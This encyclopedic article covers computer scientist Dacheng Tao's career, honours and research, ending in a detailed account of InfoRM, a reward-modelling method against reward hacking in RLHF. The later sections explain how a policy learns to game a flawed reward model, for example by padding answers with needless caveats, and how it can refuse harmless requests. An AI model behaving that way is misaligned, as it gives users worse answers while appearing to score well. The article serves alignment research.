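# Dacheng Tao: career and research, from computer vision to the alignment of language models

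## Tao's posts and honours, and the alignment problem his co-authors took up

Dacheng Tao is a computer scientist and a Distinguished University Professor at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. He became known for his work in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that interprets images and video, and in representation learning, which turns raw data such as pixels or text into compact numerical descriptions that a learning algorithm can use. He spent much of his career at two universities in Sydney, and from 2021 he directed a research academy for the Chinese online retailer JD.com.

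Since 2024 Tao has also been the last author on a series of papers about reward hacking, a fault in chatbot training. A language model learns to score well on an automatic measure of quality while its answers get worse. This is a standard problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Tao's co-authors on these papers work in Wuhan, Sydney and Shanghai. In computer science the last author is usually the senior researcher who supervised or supported the project, so his position doesn't show how much of the thinking or the experiments was his.

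Work on images and work on chatbots share an old question in representation learning, which is what a model's internal description of its input should keep and what it should discard. The automatic measure of quality is itself a trained model with an internal description of each answer, and it can go wrong when that description keeps features that have little to do with quality. InfoRM, the 2024 method that begins the series, treats reward hacking as a problem of this kind.

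### Posts

Tao grew up in northwest China, the son of an engineer. In *Ambassador for AI*, a profile for China Daily, Wilson (2017) writes that Tao liked hard mathematical problems from an early age. Some of his teachers thought he should study electrical engineering, but he chose computer science. He told Wilson that he could have gone into business but found that a university suited him, for the freedom to do research and for the students. He took an executive post at JD.com less than four years later.

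Tao has a BEng from the University of Science and Technology of China, an MPhil from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and a PhD from the University of London, according to the IEEE Computer Society's award-winner profile, *Dacheng Tao*. He completed the PhD in 2007 at Birkbeck, a University of London college, under Stephen Maybank. Cohn (2025), in the Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation entry *Tao, Dacheng*, lists him as a research fellow at Birkbeck from 2009 to 2011 and a visiting professor there until 2014.

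After his PhD, Tao held two short appointments, at Hong Kong Polytechnic University in 2007–2008 and at Nanyang Technological University in 2008–2010. Cohn lists him as an associate professor at both. The IEEE Computer Society lists him as an assistant professor at both, and gives his title at Nanyang as Nanyang Assistant Professor. The lower rank is more likely to be right, because it is the usual one for somebody a year or two out of a doctorate. "Nanyang Assistant Professor" is also a real title, and the university's *Meet Our People* lists at least one junior colleague who holds it today.

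He next became a professor at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), but the sources disagree on when. Academia Europaea's *Dacheng Tao* lists him as a professor there from 2010, and separately as a professor and Future Fellow from 2013, the latter a fellowship from the Australian Research Council. Cohn starts the professorship in 2013 but lists no main post between 2010 and 2013, so Tao probably arrived in 2010 and began the fellowship in 2013.

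The University of Sydney announced in December 2016 that Tao was joining it from across the city, in *Highly cited researcher joins School of Information Technology* (2016). His plans included finding "theoretical justifications and guarantees" for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which worked well in practice though nobody could fully explain why.

On 5 June 2017 the Australian Research Council named Tao as one of seventeen new Australian Laureate Fellows in its *June 2017 ARC grants announcement* (2017). The fellowship was for models and algorithms to process video from moving cameras, according to the University of Sydney's *AI expert awarded one of America's highest science honours* (2017). On 8 June the university launched the $7.5 million UBTECH Sydney Artificial Intelligence Centre, with Tao as director. UBTECH is a Shenzhen company that makes humanoid robots,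 and the centre was to work on robots, self-driving cars and drones, according to the university's *University partners with UBTECH to explore the future of AI* (2017). Tao's biography at Nanyang Technological University also lists him, without dates, as a former chief scientist of AI at UBTECH, so he worked for both partners, though perhaps not at the same time.

JD.com had made Tao director of its JD Explore Academy by 12 March 2021, the date of the company's *Photo Gallery* (2021). The academy, then only a few months old, covered fields from AI and data science to quantum computing and ethics, and under Tao it took up a programme on trustworthy AI. He kept his ties with universities. An IEEE Computer Society profile from his JD.com years lists him as both a vice president of the company and an adviser and chief scientist at the University of Sydney's digital science institute, with further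 visiting or adjunct posts at Tsinghua University and his undergraduate university.

The date of his return to Singapore is less clear. His Nanyang biography lists the JD.com and Sydney posts in the past tense but gives no year for the appointment that followed. His entry at The World Academy of Sciences (TWAS), *Tao Dacheng*, still lists him at JD.com and was marked as updated in 2025, but membership entries often go uncorrected for years. Z Finance's *Yan Zhijie, former head of Alibaba Tongyi Voice, joined JD Exploration Research* (2025) is better evidence, though it is an industry news item that relies on unnamed informants. It lists He Xiaodong as dean of JD's "Exploration Research Institute" by August 2025. This is apparently the same academy under another translation. If so, Tao had given up the directorship by then, possibly much earlier.

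At Nanyang, Tao is the inaugural director of the Generative AI Lab (GrAIL). Nanyang Technological University's *The Future is Generative* lists two other leaders, Chen Change Loy and Cham Tat-Jen, who also work on computer vision. The lab existed by June 2024, when Nanyang Technological University (2024) listed it among the research platforms of its new computing college, but this does not show when Tao arrived. HUN-REN's *Tao Dacheng*, a speaker profile from the Hungarian research network of that name, also lists a courtesy appointment in Nanyang's medical school and names AI safety among his recent interests, along with generative AI and trustworthy AI.

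### Fellowships and prizes

Nearly all of Tao's honours are for representation learning, computer vision and related work, and the main ones date from 2015 to 2022, before the first of the reward-hacking papers. The honours are good evidence of his standing in those fields, but no evidence either way about his work on alignment.

The plainest citation belongs to the 2021 Edward J. McCluskey Technical Achievement Award, which the IEEE Computer Society gave him "for exceptional contributions to representation learning and its applications". (The IEEE is the international professional body for electrical and electronic engineers; it had already made him a Fellow in 2015.)

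The Australian Academy of Science elected Tao in 2018. Its citation, in *xii- Tile*, is for "learning succinct, robust, and effective representations" of data that have very many dimensions or come from several tasks or sources at once. A photograph of a million pixels, for example, takes at least a million numbers to write down. A succinct representation replaces them with far fewer numbers, and a robust one changes little when the picture is noisy. Raw images, video and text are hard to use for jobs such as sorting items into classes, according to the University of Sydney's *Academic recognised for excellence in data mining* (2019), which reported his research award from the IEEE's data mining conference. The Academy's longer account, *Dacheng Tao*, also credits him with new ways to explain "why, when and how a learning model performs well" and with algorithms for face recognition, autonomous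 driving and web image search.

He has won two Eureka Prizes, the Australian Museum's national science awards. The first, in 2015, was for international scientific collaboration. The Australian Museum's *2015 Scopus Eureka Prize for Excellence in International Scientific Collaboration* (2015) cites the joint development of models that improve the use of big data across many sciences. It highlights subspace learning, a way of analysing data with many dimensions to find the few that matter for a given question. His collaborators included biomedical researchers, police and security agencies, and smart-card operators. Tao had not expected to win, because one of the rival teams had 200 members. "I don't think this award belongs to me only," he said in the University of Technology Sydney's *UTS claims double Eureka*, and he shared the credit with his colleagues, collaborators and students.

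The second was the 2020 prize for excellence in data science, for advances in the theory and technology of deep learning that led to new algorithms for detecting objects and enhancing images. The judges' summary in the Australian Museum's *Research & Innovation* (2020) opens with a remark that accidents involving driverless cars had lowered society's trust in AI, but the achievements it then lists are technical.

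Several learned societies have also elected him. Academia Europaea made him a foreign member in its informatics section in 2016. The American Association for the Advancement of Science elected him a fellow in 2017, one of two Australian academics among 396 new fellows. In 2019 he became a Fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computer scientists. The University of Sydney's *Professor Dacheng Tao named ACM Fellow* (2019) reports that less than one percent of ACM members are Fellows and that 58 were named that year. The World Academy of Sciences (TWAS) elected him in engineering in 2022.

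Counts of his publications vary so much that each needs its source. TWAS gives "over 200", Nanyang Technological University "over 300" and HUN-REN "over 1,200". The age of the biographies does not explain the spread, since a version in Academia Europaea's *Dacheng Tao*, which Tao last edited in August 2016, already has "400+". HUN-REN gives by far the most publications but fewer citations (112,000) than Nanyang (146,000). The low figures may cover only selected journals and conferences, but all of these biographies use much the same phrase about prestigious venues, so their wording doesn't show what each one counted. Other researchers clearly cite him heavily. According to the University of Sydney, he was one of 147 academics worldwide on the Highly Cited Researchers list in two fields in 2017.

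### RLHF and reward hacking

Tao's alignment papers concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a model that can continue any text into one that answers people helpfully. RLHF has three stages. Developers first train the model on examples of the answers they want, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Next, people read pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score in place of the human judges. In the last stage, developers train the SFT model further, now called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely.

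The comparisons record which answers people chose but not why. Suppose the better answers in the collection also tended to be longer and more careful. The reward model may then give high scores to length and caution themselves, and PPO will reinforce whatever scores well. If somebody asks how long to boil an egg, the chatbot might reply with six paragraphs on salmonella, allergies and seeing a doctor, which is a worse answer with a higher score. This is called reward hacking. It requires no intention to cheat, because it results from repeatedly training the chatbot to raise a flawed score.

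Developers usually limit reward hacking with a KL penalty, named after Kullback and Leibler, the two mathematicians behind a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. During training, developers compare how likely the policy and the SFT model are to write each word, and they deduct from the reward an amount that grows with the gap. The SFT model would hardly ever have written six paragraphs about an egg, so the policy now loses reward for doing so. But it also loses reward when it has learned to be right where the SFT model was wrong. If the penalty is too low, the policy can still hack the reward, but raising it too far keeps the policy so close to the SFT model that it learns very little.

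## Research from image recognition to language models, and Tao's statements on AI safety

Tao's early research was about recognizing people in pictures. A picture contains thousands of numbers, but a researcher may have only a few pictures of each person to learn from. In Sydney he also studied training data with wrong labels and data from sources that each show only part of what they describe. Language models became a large part of his work later, at JD.com.

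### Separating people in few dimensions

Tao's doctoral thesis, *Discriminative Linear and Multilinear Subspace Methods* (2008), started from a classic technique called linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA treats each picture as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. It looks for a few directions in that space along which pictures of the same person lie close together and pictures of different people lie far apart. To find them, it computes two large tables, called scatter matrices. One records how far each person's average picture lies from the overall average, and the other records how far individual pictures lie from their own person's average. LDA then picks the directions in which the first spread is largest relative to the second. A picture's position along those directions replaces its thousands of pixel values.

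The thesis lists four faults in LDA. Three come from its definition: it assumes that all classes spread out in the same way, it assumes that each class forms a single cluster, and it tends to merge classes that lie close together, because the pairs that are far apart dominate its score. Tao's remedy was to measure the separation of each pair of classes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and to maximize the geometric mean of the results. A geometric mean multiplies its terms, so one overlapping pair, with a divergence near zero, drags the whole score down however well the other pairs separate. (The KL penalty in RLHF uses the same divergence, but it is a standard tool throughout statistics, so this is no sign of a connection.)

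The fourth fault is the shortage of examples. A picture of 100 by 80 pixels becomes a vector of 8,000 numbers, so each scatter matrix has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, or 64 million entries. With 300 training pictures of 100 people, the matrix for differences within a person can cover at most 200 of the 8,000 dimensions. In the remaining directions, pictures of the same person seem not to differ, so the denominator of LDA's ratio is zero. Such a direction can separate the training pictures perfectly but be useless for new ones.

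Tao addressed this by keeping the picture as a grid. His method, general tensor discriminant analysis (GTDA), learns one set of directions for the rows and another for the columns. (A tensor is a grid of numbers with any number of dimensions.) It replaces each of LDA's two scatter matrices with a pair of much smaller ones, with 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries for one side of the grid and 80 × 80 = 6,400 for the other. The pair has 16,400 entries, about 3,900 times fewer than the original 64 million. The grid also preserves the layout of the picture, whereas two pixels that touch in the picture can end up a hundred places apart in a long vector, which doesn't record that they were neighbours.

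The row directions and the column directions depend on each other, so GTDA alternates between them, holding one set fixed while it computes the best version of the other. Tao, Li and colleagues proved in *General Tensor Discriminant Analysis and Gabor Features for Gait Recognition* that this procedure converges, because no step can lower the score and the score has an upper limit. In their tests, it usually took three to five rounds. An earlier grid method for recognizing faces had no such guarantee, and its training did not converge.

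They tested GTDA on gait, the way a person walks, using 1,870 outdoor video sequences of 122 people. For each walker, they averaged the silhouettes over one cycle of steps into one grey picture. GTDA alone identified the walker correctly on its first guess 41.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for plain LDA. Running GTDA first and LDA on its output improved accuracy to 56.5%, slightly above the 55.8% of the best earlier method in the comparison. Adding Gabor filters, which pick out edges and stripes at particular sizes and angles, raised the figure to 60.6%, so most of the lead over earlier work came from the filters.

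Even the best version recognized only 32% of people when they walked on concrete instead of grass, and 16% when the second recording was made months later, with different shoes and clothes, compared with 91% when only the camera angle changed. According to the paper, ordinary LDA is the better choice when there are plenty of training pictures, because GTDA has too few adjustable numbers to fit the data well.

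### Learning from wrong labels

At the University of Technology Sydney, Tao worked with Tongliang Liu on training data with some false labels. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) assumes that each example has a true class and that its label flips at random, with a probability that depends only on that class. The learning algorithm receives only the labels after the flips.

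Suppose there are two classes and a quarter of the labels in each flip to the other. For a certain kind of picture, the noisy data give class 1 a probability of 0.7. Call the true probability *p*. A picture can have the label "class 1" either because it belongs there and kept its label, or because it belongs to class 2 and lost its label:

0.7 = 0.75 × *p* + 0.25 × (1 − *p*)

The right-hand side simplifies to 0.5 × *p* + 0.25, so *p* = (0.7 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.9. Random flips move every probability towards the middle, and the formula reverses this. The general formula subtracts the rate at which the other class turns into this one from the probability after flipping, then divides by one minus the sum of the two flip rates.

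Liu and Tao use this correction to decide how much each training example should count. The weight is the true probability of a label divided by its noisy probability. In the example, a picture labeled "class 1" gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, and a similar picture labeled "class 2" gets 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33. The second label is probably a mistake, so it has less influence. Liu and Tao proved that with the right weights and enough data, any of the usual measures of training error leads to the same classifier as clean labels would. Developers can therefore keep their existing training method and change only the weights.

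The weights depend on the flip rates, which are unknown and must be estimated. Liu and Tao's method relies on pictures that are unmistakably cats. Such a picture can have the label "dog" only through a flip, so the share of "dog" labels among them is the flip rate for cats. In practice, the algorithm estimates the probability of the label "dog" for every training picture and uses the lowest value as the flip rate. If the collection contains no unmistakable cats, the estimate is too high.

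Errors in the estimated flip rate matter a good deal. If the true rate in the example is 0.25 but the estimate is 0.20, the corrected probability falls from 0.9 to 0.83. If the estimate is 0.30, the corrected probability rises to 1.0, and the algorithm treats a doubtful case as certain. The 0.7 is also an estimate. Liu and Tao found that logistic regression, the obvious way to get it, did not perform well, so they used a method that directly estimates the ratio of two probability densities.

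The assumption about random flips is the weakest part. People mislabel blurred or unusual pictures more often than clear ones, so the chance of an error depends on the picture as well as its class. Tao and his colleagues later studied this harder case. His staff page, *陶大程*, at USTC, where he took his first degree, lists two 2020 papers with Liu on noise that varies from one example to the next.

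The comparisons that train a reward model are also labels, and some are wrong because judges get tired or misread an answer. The InfoRM paper includes a test with a quarter of the labels flipped. The two methods address a similar problem, but there is no documented evidence that the later one grew out of the earlier one. Liu and Tao's formula also would not stop a chatbot from giving needlessly long answers. If judges tend to favour long answers, their errors all lean the same way and depend on the answer being judged, which the formula assumes does not happen.

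### Combining several views

Tao's other main line of work in these years was multi-view learning. A view is one source of information about an object, or one way of describing it. A photograph might have a view made of its colours, another of its textures and a third of its caption. Xu, Tao and Xu (2019), in *Multi-view Intact Space Learning*, give the example of security cameras in a public place. No single camera covers the whole scene, so a system that looks for danger has to combine them. (The date is that of the online copy. Tao's address on the paper is still the University of Technology Sydney, so the work is some years older.)

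Their method assumes that every object has one complete hidden description, and that each view is a partial and noisy projection of it. The algorithm searches for the hidden descriptions and projections that together best reproduce all the views. A faulty camera could spoil the search, so they chose a measure of error that grows slowly, which still counts the faulty camera but keeps it from outweighing all the others. Ordinary squared error counts a miss of 10 units as 100 and a miss of 100 units as 10,000. Their measure, the Cauchy loss, counts the same misses as about 4.6 and 9.2 when its scale is set to one unit.

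A second paper by the same three authors is more directly relevant to Tao's alignment work because it uses the information bottleneck, a principle for deciding what a compact description of an input should contain. The description should keep as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about everything else in the input. These aims conflict because discarding information eventually reduces accuracy, so a developer has to balance them.

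The original information bottleneck principle covers a single source of input. Joining several views end to end and treating them as one ignores what is particular to each. In *Large-Margin Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, Xu, Tao and Xu (2014) instead treated the views as several senders in a communication system. A bottleneck filters each sender's message, and the method then pushes the filtered messages of different classes as far apart as possible. They proved that the method is more robust when the views complement each other, and that agreement between views improves the guarantee on its accuracy with new data.

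*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, points out the method's main limitation, which is that it compresses each view by a linear projection. Every number in the short description is a weighted sum of the original ones, which is too simple when the views relate to each other in complicated ways. Deep networks can handle such relations, but then the amount of information in a description becomes very hard to calculate. In *Variational Distillation for Multi-View Learning* (2022), Tian, Zhang and colleagues, with Tao as last author, found a way to train such networks without explicitly calculating that amount. Their method removes information that is irrelevant to the task, as well as information that appears in only one view.

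InfoRM applies the same principle to reward models. Tao was publishing on information bottlenecks ten years earlier, so an influence is plausible, though again no source documents one. The reward model's task is also harder in one respect, because several views can be checked against each other, whereas a reward model usually has only the text of an answer. If longer answers won most of the comparisons, then length does carry information about the label, and it is not obvious why a bottleneck would discard it.

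### Trustworthy AI and language models at JD.com

JD Explore Academy made trustworthy AI one of its three main fields, alongside quantum machine learning and what it called "super deep learning". Its job notice for the trustworthy AI group, *Research Scientist*, divides the subject into deep learning theory and explainability, privacy, AI ethics, and "AI + X", a common label for the use of AI in other fields. The group wanted strong mathematicians or programmers, and preferred mathematicians with competition medals. Its contact, Fengxiang He, had already written with Tao about why deep networks work on data they have never seen. The notice suggests that the group leaned towards theory, though a job advertisement is weak evidence of what its members worked on.

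The academy also built language models, a fairly new area for Tao. Of the fifty papers on USTC's list, which covers 2018 to early 2021, only two are mainly about language. In October 2022 the academy's Vega v2 model ranked first on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding. Typical tasks are deciding whether one sentence follows from another, or which person a pronoun refers to.

Vega v2 learned to predict words hidden from its training text. Developers of such models usually hide words at random, but many of those words are too easy to guess. In *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2022) first trained Vega v2 in the usual way, then ran the training text through it again to find the words it still got wrong. In the sentence "Thomas Edison was an American inventor and businessman", for example,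 the model gave "excellent" a probability of 0.44 and "American" only 0.40. It had learned what kind of word fits there but not the fact about Edison. Zhong, Ding and colleagues then hid words of this kind on purpose and trained the model further.

More than one word can fit a gap, so they also softened the training target, giving half the weight to the original word and half to the model's own probabilities after seeing the whole sentence. For tests with very little training data (one had 250 examples), they carried over what the model had learned from a related test.

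Vega v2 averaged 91.3, against 89.8 for the human baseline and 91.2 for the closest rival model in the report's comparison. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while Google's PaLM had 540 billion and scored 90.4. Zhong and colleagues concluded that making models ever larger might not be cost-effective. One leaderboard is limited evidence for that conclusion. Vega v2 had its best results on four tests with relatively little training data, and it came behind all four rivals on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. It was also built to understand text, whereas PaLM could write it. Training Vega v2 was still expensive, as the first stage alone kept 320 high-end processors busy for 30 days.

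ChatGPT appeared the following month. *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, used GLUE, the easier predecessor of SuperGLUE, to compare it with four models in the style of BERT, Google's influential language model of 2018. Those four models had each received extra training for the tests. ChatGPT was far better at judging whether one statement follows from another, about as good at answering questions and telling positive from negative opinions, and worse at recognizing when two sentences mean the same thing. More careful prompts improved its results.

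These scores are out of date, and both benchmarks have long been too easy for current models. ChatGPT was trained with RLHF, but the study measured its understanding and did not examine how its training might have gone wrong.

Liang Ding and Lefei Zhang, two of Tao's co-authors on InfoRM, had both worked with him before he joined JD.com. Ding published a paper with him in 2020 on how language models represent word order across languages, then was joint first author of the Vega v2 report and worked on the ChatGPT study. Zhang came from image research and worked with Tao on a 2020 paper about filling in missing parts of pictures. Bo Du of Wuhan University also worked on that paper, Vega v2 and the ChatGPT study, so the partnership with Wuhan was several years old when the reward-hacking papers began. Tongliang Liu, Chang Xu and Chao Xu, Tao's co-authors on the noisy-label and multi-view papers,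 did not work on InfoRM, and neither did anyone from the 2022 bottleneck paper except Tao, so he is the only shared author who could have carried ideas from those papers into InfoRM.

### Tao's statements on AI safety

The HUN-REN profile lists AI safety, trustworthy AI, quantum machine learning and decentralised optimisation among Tao's interests. On 12 September 2021 he gave a talk called "Foundations of Deep Learning and Trustworthy AI" at a forum of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

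His abstract for the talk appears in 图与推荐's *直播* (2021), a Chinese notice of the online broadcast. It concerns why large deep learning networks often do well on new data. Such networks can memorize training data even when the labels are random, so in principle they could memorize their examples and fail on anything new. Tao wrote that existing measures of a network's capacity fail for very large models, because they usually grow with the size of the network, and that there was still no clear explanation for the networks' success. This continues the search for theoretical guarantees that he had announced when he joined the University of Sydney in 2016. The abstract mentions trustworthiness only in the title and doesn't discuss misuse, risk or regulation.

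Tao includes AI safety in his list of interests, but neither the list nor the abstract gives his opinion of how serious the risks are or what governments should do about them. His name on a technical paper with several authors doesn't show his opinion either.

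## InfoRM, the 2024 method for training reward models that ignore irrelevant features

InfoRM, short for information-theoretic reward modeling, applies the information bottleneck to the reward model in RLHF. Miao, Zhang and colleagues first described it in *InfoRM* in February 2024 and presented the finished paper on 12 December at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

The first author, Yuchun Miao, who gave the conference talk, and the corresponding author, Lefei Zhang, were both at Wuhan University. The corresponding author is often the first author's supervisor, so Lefei Zhang may have run the project day to day. Sen Zhang and Liang Ding were at the University of Sydney, and Rong Bao was at Fudan University in Shanghai. Tao is listed last, with an affiliation at Nanyang Technological University, so he had a post there by the end of 2024. Funding came from the National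 Natural Science Foundation of China and two Singaporean bodies, the National Research Foundation and the Cyber Security Agency.

### Why reward models learn the wrong features

Miao and colleagues trace reward hacking mainly to reward misgeneralization, in which a reward model scores answers by features that went along with preference in its training data but are not what people wanted. More data doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose the preferred answer in every comparison is both longer and more detailed. A reward model that scores length fits those comparisons as well as one that scores detail, and more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish the two. Their scores diverge only when PPO starts to change the policy, which can then produce long answers with no detail.

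The reward models' accuracy fits this account. On new comparisons from the same collection as the training data, a standard reward model picked the preferred answer 73.6% of the time for helpfulness and 72.3% for harmlessness. InfoRM's scores were almost the same, at 73.7% and 72.7%. Two other tests used data from outside that collection. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the standard model scored 40.6% and InfoRM 46.9%. On AlpacaEval, InfoRM led by only about one point.

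*RRM*, a separate paper from 2025, similarly argues that reward models fail to distinguish preferences that depend on the question from features such as length and format that do not. It addresses this by adding training examples, whereas InfoRM changes the reward model itself.

### Making each feature pay for itself

A standard reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model, with an extra layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number. Its training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into the probability that one item beats another:

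probability that the preferred answer wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of preferred − score of rejected))

The probability that the model assigns to the preferred answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. With scores of 2 and 1, that probability is 0.73. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability, here 0.31. A gap of 2 would lower the loss to 0.13, and scoring the wrong answer 1 point above the preferred one would raise it to 1.31. Any feature that widens the gap in the right direction on average, even slightly, reduces the loss, and the loss includes no penalty for using that feature.

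InfoRM introduces a price. It aims to maximize

I(*S*; *Y*) − β × I(*X*; *S* | *Y*)

Here *X* is the text of the question and its answers, *Y* is the record of which answer people preferred, and *S* is the reward model's internal representation, a short list of numbers that it computes from the text. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. I(*S*; *Y*) is how much information the representation contains about people's choice, and I(*X*; *S* | *Y*) is how much it contains about the text beyond what the choice already provides. The number β determines the size of the penalty for this extra information.

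Nobody can calculate either quantity directly for something as varied as text, so Miao and colleagues work with a lower bound, a computable quantity that never exceeds the real objective. They derive it in three steps:

1. They replace I(*X*; *S* | *Y*) with I(*X*; *S*), everything that the representation holds about the text. This can't be smaller, because the reward model computes *S* from the text alone, so anything *S* reveals about the choice is also information about the text.
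2. They replace I(*X*; *S*) with something that is at least as large and easy to compute. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the representation of each answer and a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. They replace I(*S*; *Y*) with the reward model's success at predicting the choices, which cannot exceed the information available (apart from a constant that training does not affect).

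After the first step, the penalty applies to both useful and useless information. The model keeps a useful feature only because the better predictions it allows outweigh the penalty.

In the actual model, an encoder reads each answer together with its question. The encoder is a language model with an extra layer, and it gives a mean and a spread for each dimension of the representation. The best version had 128 dimensions. The program then draws a random point by taking each mean and adding the spread times a random number from the standard Gaussian. A small network called the scoring head converts the point into a score, which goes into the Bradley–Terry loss. Both answers in the pair also pay the divergence penalty, multiplied by β. (This is separate from the KL penalty in RLHF, which acts on the policy. InfoRM's penalty acts on the reward model, before the policy's reinforcement learning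 begins.)

The random draw limits how much the representation can hold. If a dimension has mean 0 and spread 1 for every answer, the drawn value has nothing to do with the text, and the dimension costs nothing. To carry information, the encoder has to move the mean or narrow the spread, and both cost something. For mean *m* and spread *s*, the price of one dimension is

½ × (*m*² + *s*² − 1 − ln *s*²)

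With a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5, this comes to β × ½ × (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or 0.82β.

Suppose one dimension records length, with a mean of +1 for long answers and −1 for short ones and a spread of 0.5 for both. The penalty for a pair with one long and one short answer is 1.64 × β, or about 0.16 at β = 0.1, the value that worked best in the experiments. If using length widens a typical score gap from 1 to 1.5, the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.20. This reduction of 0.11 is smaller than the penalty, so training would shrink the dimension. If length widens the gap to 2, the loss falls by 0.19, which is more than the penalty, so training would keep the dimension.

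The bottleneck removes features that only weakly predict people's choices, whether or not those features are irrelevant. Miao and colleagues write that only features that genuinely reflect human preferences remain, but the objective doesn't guarantee this, because the recorded choices are its only evidence of what people want. If the representation already records detail, length may drop out, since it then adds little to the predictions but carries the same penalty. But length is easy to measure, and a reward model that encodes it first could leave out detail for the same reason. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, a 2026 paper that also draws on the information bottleneck, treats length as an almost inevitable bias, because the detailed answers that people prefer have more words.

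Whether InfoRM ignores length therefore has to be tested by experiment. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers on twelve sets of prompts than policies trained with a standard reward model. This would be expected if length no longer affected the score, but a reward model that changed the policy less would have a similar effect. Miao and colleagues also report that policies trained with InfoRM refused fewer harmless requests, and they illustrate this with selected examples.

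"InfoRM" also includes a theorem that gives an upper bound on the difference between the reward model's error in training and its error on new examples. The bound is lower when the representation keeps less information about the text. It can be far above the actual difference, so the theorem supports the general approach more than it predicts any result. The proof comes from a 2022 article by Sen Zhang, Jing Zhang and Tao on odometry, the problem of working out how a camera or robot has moved. Miao and colleagues also cite that article as an inspiration for InfoRM. This is a documented link between the method and Tao's earlier research, but Sen Zhang was the article's first author and is at least as likely as Tao to have brought the idea to the project.

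### A test with a model in place of people

Reward hacking is hard to measure in ordinary RLHF because there is no true score to compare with the reward model's score. Miao and colleagues first used a simulation, following a design from earlier research, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges. Smaller proxy reward models learn from its choices, and the policy trains on a proxy's scores while the researchers track the gold score. If the proxy score rises and the gold score falls, the policy is hacking the reward.

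The gold model was based on Vicuna, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters. The policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxies had between 70 million and 1.4 billion. The policy first learned from 10,000 example answers, then wrote two answers to each of 20,000 instructions for the gold model to rank. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped a quarter of the rankings to imitate disagreement among human judges. They then trained the policy with PPO on another 20,000 instructions.

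With the standard proxy, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, and flipped labels made this worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with or without flipped labels. Switching to InfoRM also helped more than enlarging a standard proxy, and larger versions of InfoRM did better still.

Raising the weight of a KL penalty to 0.001 made training with the standard proxy more stable, but raising it further lowered the final gold score. InfoRM beat the standard proxy at every weight tested.

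Miao and colleagues also ran PPO on instructions from Flan, which differ from those in the comparison data. An early version of the paper reported that this lowered the gold score by about 7% for InfoRM and 20% to 25% for the competing methods. This is the most direct support for the claim that InfoRM generalizes better, because the reward model had to score answers to unfamiliar kinds of instructions.

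The gold model is itself an imperfect reward model, so a high gold score means agreement with Vicuna, not necessarily with people. The labels were also flipped at random, whereas judges who favour long answers make errors in one direction. Those errors would be harder for a bottleneck to remove, because they make length a better predictor of the label.

### Tests judged by GPT-4

For more realistic tests, Miao and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues. The policy started from Vicuna. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of policies trained in other ways. They showed GPT-4 each pair twice, with the order reversed, because such judges can favour whichever answer comes first. They also used prompts from AlpacaFarm, which were outside the training collection. In a separate experiment, they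 trained models to summarize Reddit posts.

Two of the rival methods use several reward models. An ensemble scores each answer with all of them and lowers the reward when their scores differ. WARM (weight averaged reward models) averages the parameters of the trained models to make a single one.

| InfoRM's wins/ties/losses (%) | against WARM | against an ensemble | against a standard reward model with KL penalty | against a standard reward model | against the SFT model |
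|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 41.1/33.4/25.5 | 43.1/33.1/23.8 | 49.0/31.5/19.5 | 54.5/33.5/12.0 | 57.0/27.0/16.0 |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 49.3/38.5/12.2 | 49.3/34.8/15.9 | 44.3/44.2/11.4 | 54.2/32.3/13.3 | 57.1/26.2/16.6 |
| AlpacaFarm | 30.3/40.5/29.2 | 37.3/37.8/24.9 | 38.5/35.2/26.3 | 45.1/31.4/23.5 | 48.9/30.8/20.2 |
| Reddit summaries | 63.1/18.6/18.3 | 61.4/28.1/10.5 | 68.6/21.5/9.8 | 70.4/17.9/11.6 | 73.1/17.3/9.5 |

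InfoRM won more often than it lost in every comparison. Its lead was largest on the Reddit summaries and smallest on AlpacaFarm, where it was practically level with WARM. It also improved other methods when combined with them. An ensemble of InfoRM models beat an ordinary ensemble by 48.7% to 15.6% on Anthropic-Helpful, and WARM with InfoRM beat ordinary WARM by 47.6% to 17.2%.

The table uses the best settings that Miao and colleagues found for each competing method, and the choice of settings affects the results considerably. On Anthropic-Harmless, InfoRM won 66.5% of comparisons against a standard reward model with a poorly chosen learning rate, but 54.2% against one with the best learning rate. On Anthropic-Helpful, it won 49.0% against a policy trained with a KL penalty weight of 0.001 and 62.0% against one trained with a weight of 0.1. The policy with the heavier penalty performed worse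 than one with no penalty.

InfoRM worked best with β = 0.1 and 128 dimensions, the highest values tried. Higher values might work better, and a developer with a different model or dataset would have to search for the best settings again.

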